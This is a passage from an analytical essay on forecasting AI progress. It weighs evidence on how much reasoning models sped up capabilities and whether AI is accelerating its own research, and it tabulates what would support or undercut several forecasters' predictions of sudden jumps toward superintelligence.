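The answer was about nine times as much on a test of graduate-level science. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100. If progress is threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and rarely 10 times.

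The estimate somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. In Anthropic's models, roughly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale came from longer thinking and half from the training. The gain was large in mathematics, but reasoning models were barely better at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken.

Across many tests, the change looks more like a bend than a jump. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that Epoch AI's index of general ability rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, and it found that progress sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. These 1.9-fold and 1.4-fold increases in the rate of progress are close to what the LessWrong commenter expects from a new design. But the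 rise in Epoch AI's index quickened five months before o1 came out, so reasoning models may not explain all of the change.

Reasoning models were mostly an addition to language models. They are still transformers that write one token at a time, and developers build them from ordinary pretrained models. No separate line of reasoning models trailed the frontier for years and then overtook it. One could call them a hybrid of language models and reinforcement learning, which had already produced AlphaZero without any imitation of human play. The share of their ability that comes from reinforcement learning could keep growing. Either way, they show that the trend can bend without a crossover, but not what would happen if a new method replaced language models altogether.

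The trend could also bend because AI speeds up its own development, and an analyst could mistake this for the effect of a new method. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated parts of the work. Decrypt reported that Google's internal index had risen steadily, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But in late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A measured trend is better evidence than an interview, but the effect may have grown since the report.

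### What would separate the forecasts

| Forecast | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: weaker versions come first | Each new version of a challenger earns more and trails by less | A leading system whose predecessors nobody could use |
| Alexander: same level, same rate | Language models stall, and a new method restores the old pace within months | A long plateau, or a company abandoning language models while they still improve |
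| The commenter: a kink of 1.5 to 2 times | About two years from invention to crossover, then faster growth | Growth that stays the same or rises far more than twofold |
| Byrnes: 0 to 2 years to superintelligence | A small system that learns language from little data, then improves rapidly with little extra research | Years of useful but limited brain-like systems |

Byrnes's forecast is the hardest to check in advance, because he expects the method to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds. A lack of visible progress is therefore almost no evidence against the forecast. The best early test is to measure how much a small system can learn from scratch with little data and computing power, since he expects the new method to have an enormous advantage under those conditions. Researchers could run such tests every year without waiting for a product.

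After a release, analysts can tell a jump from a bend by how quickly the gain appears. If Epoch AI's index went from rising 15 points a year to rising 30, it would be 7.5 points above the old trend after six months. A 7.5-point jump would appear on the first day. Analysts should compare the new model with the best one from any company, and ask when the new model's developer first had a version that matched the frontier. If that was a year before the release, much of the jump came from the delay, and earlier releases could have shown outsiders a bend instead.
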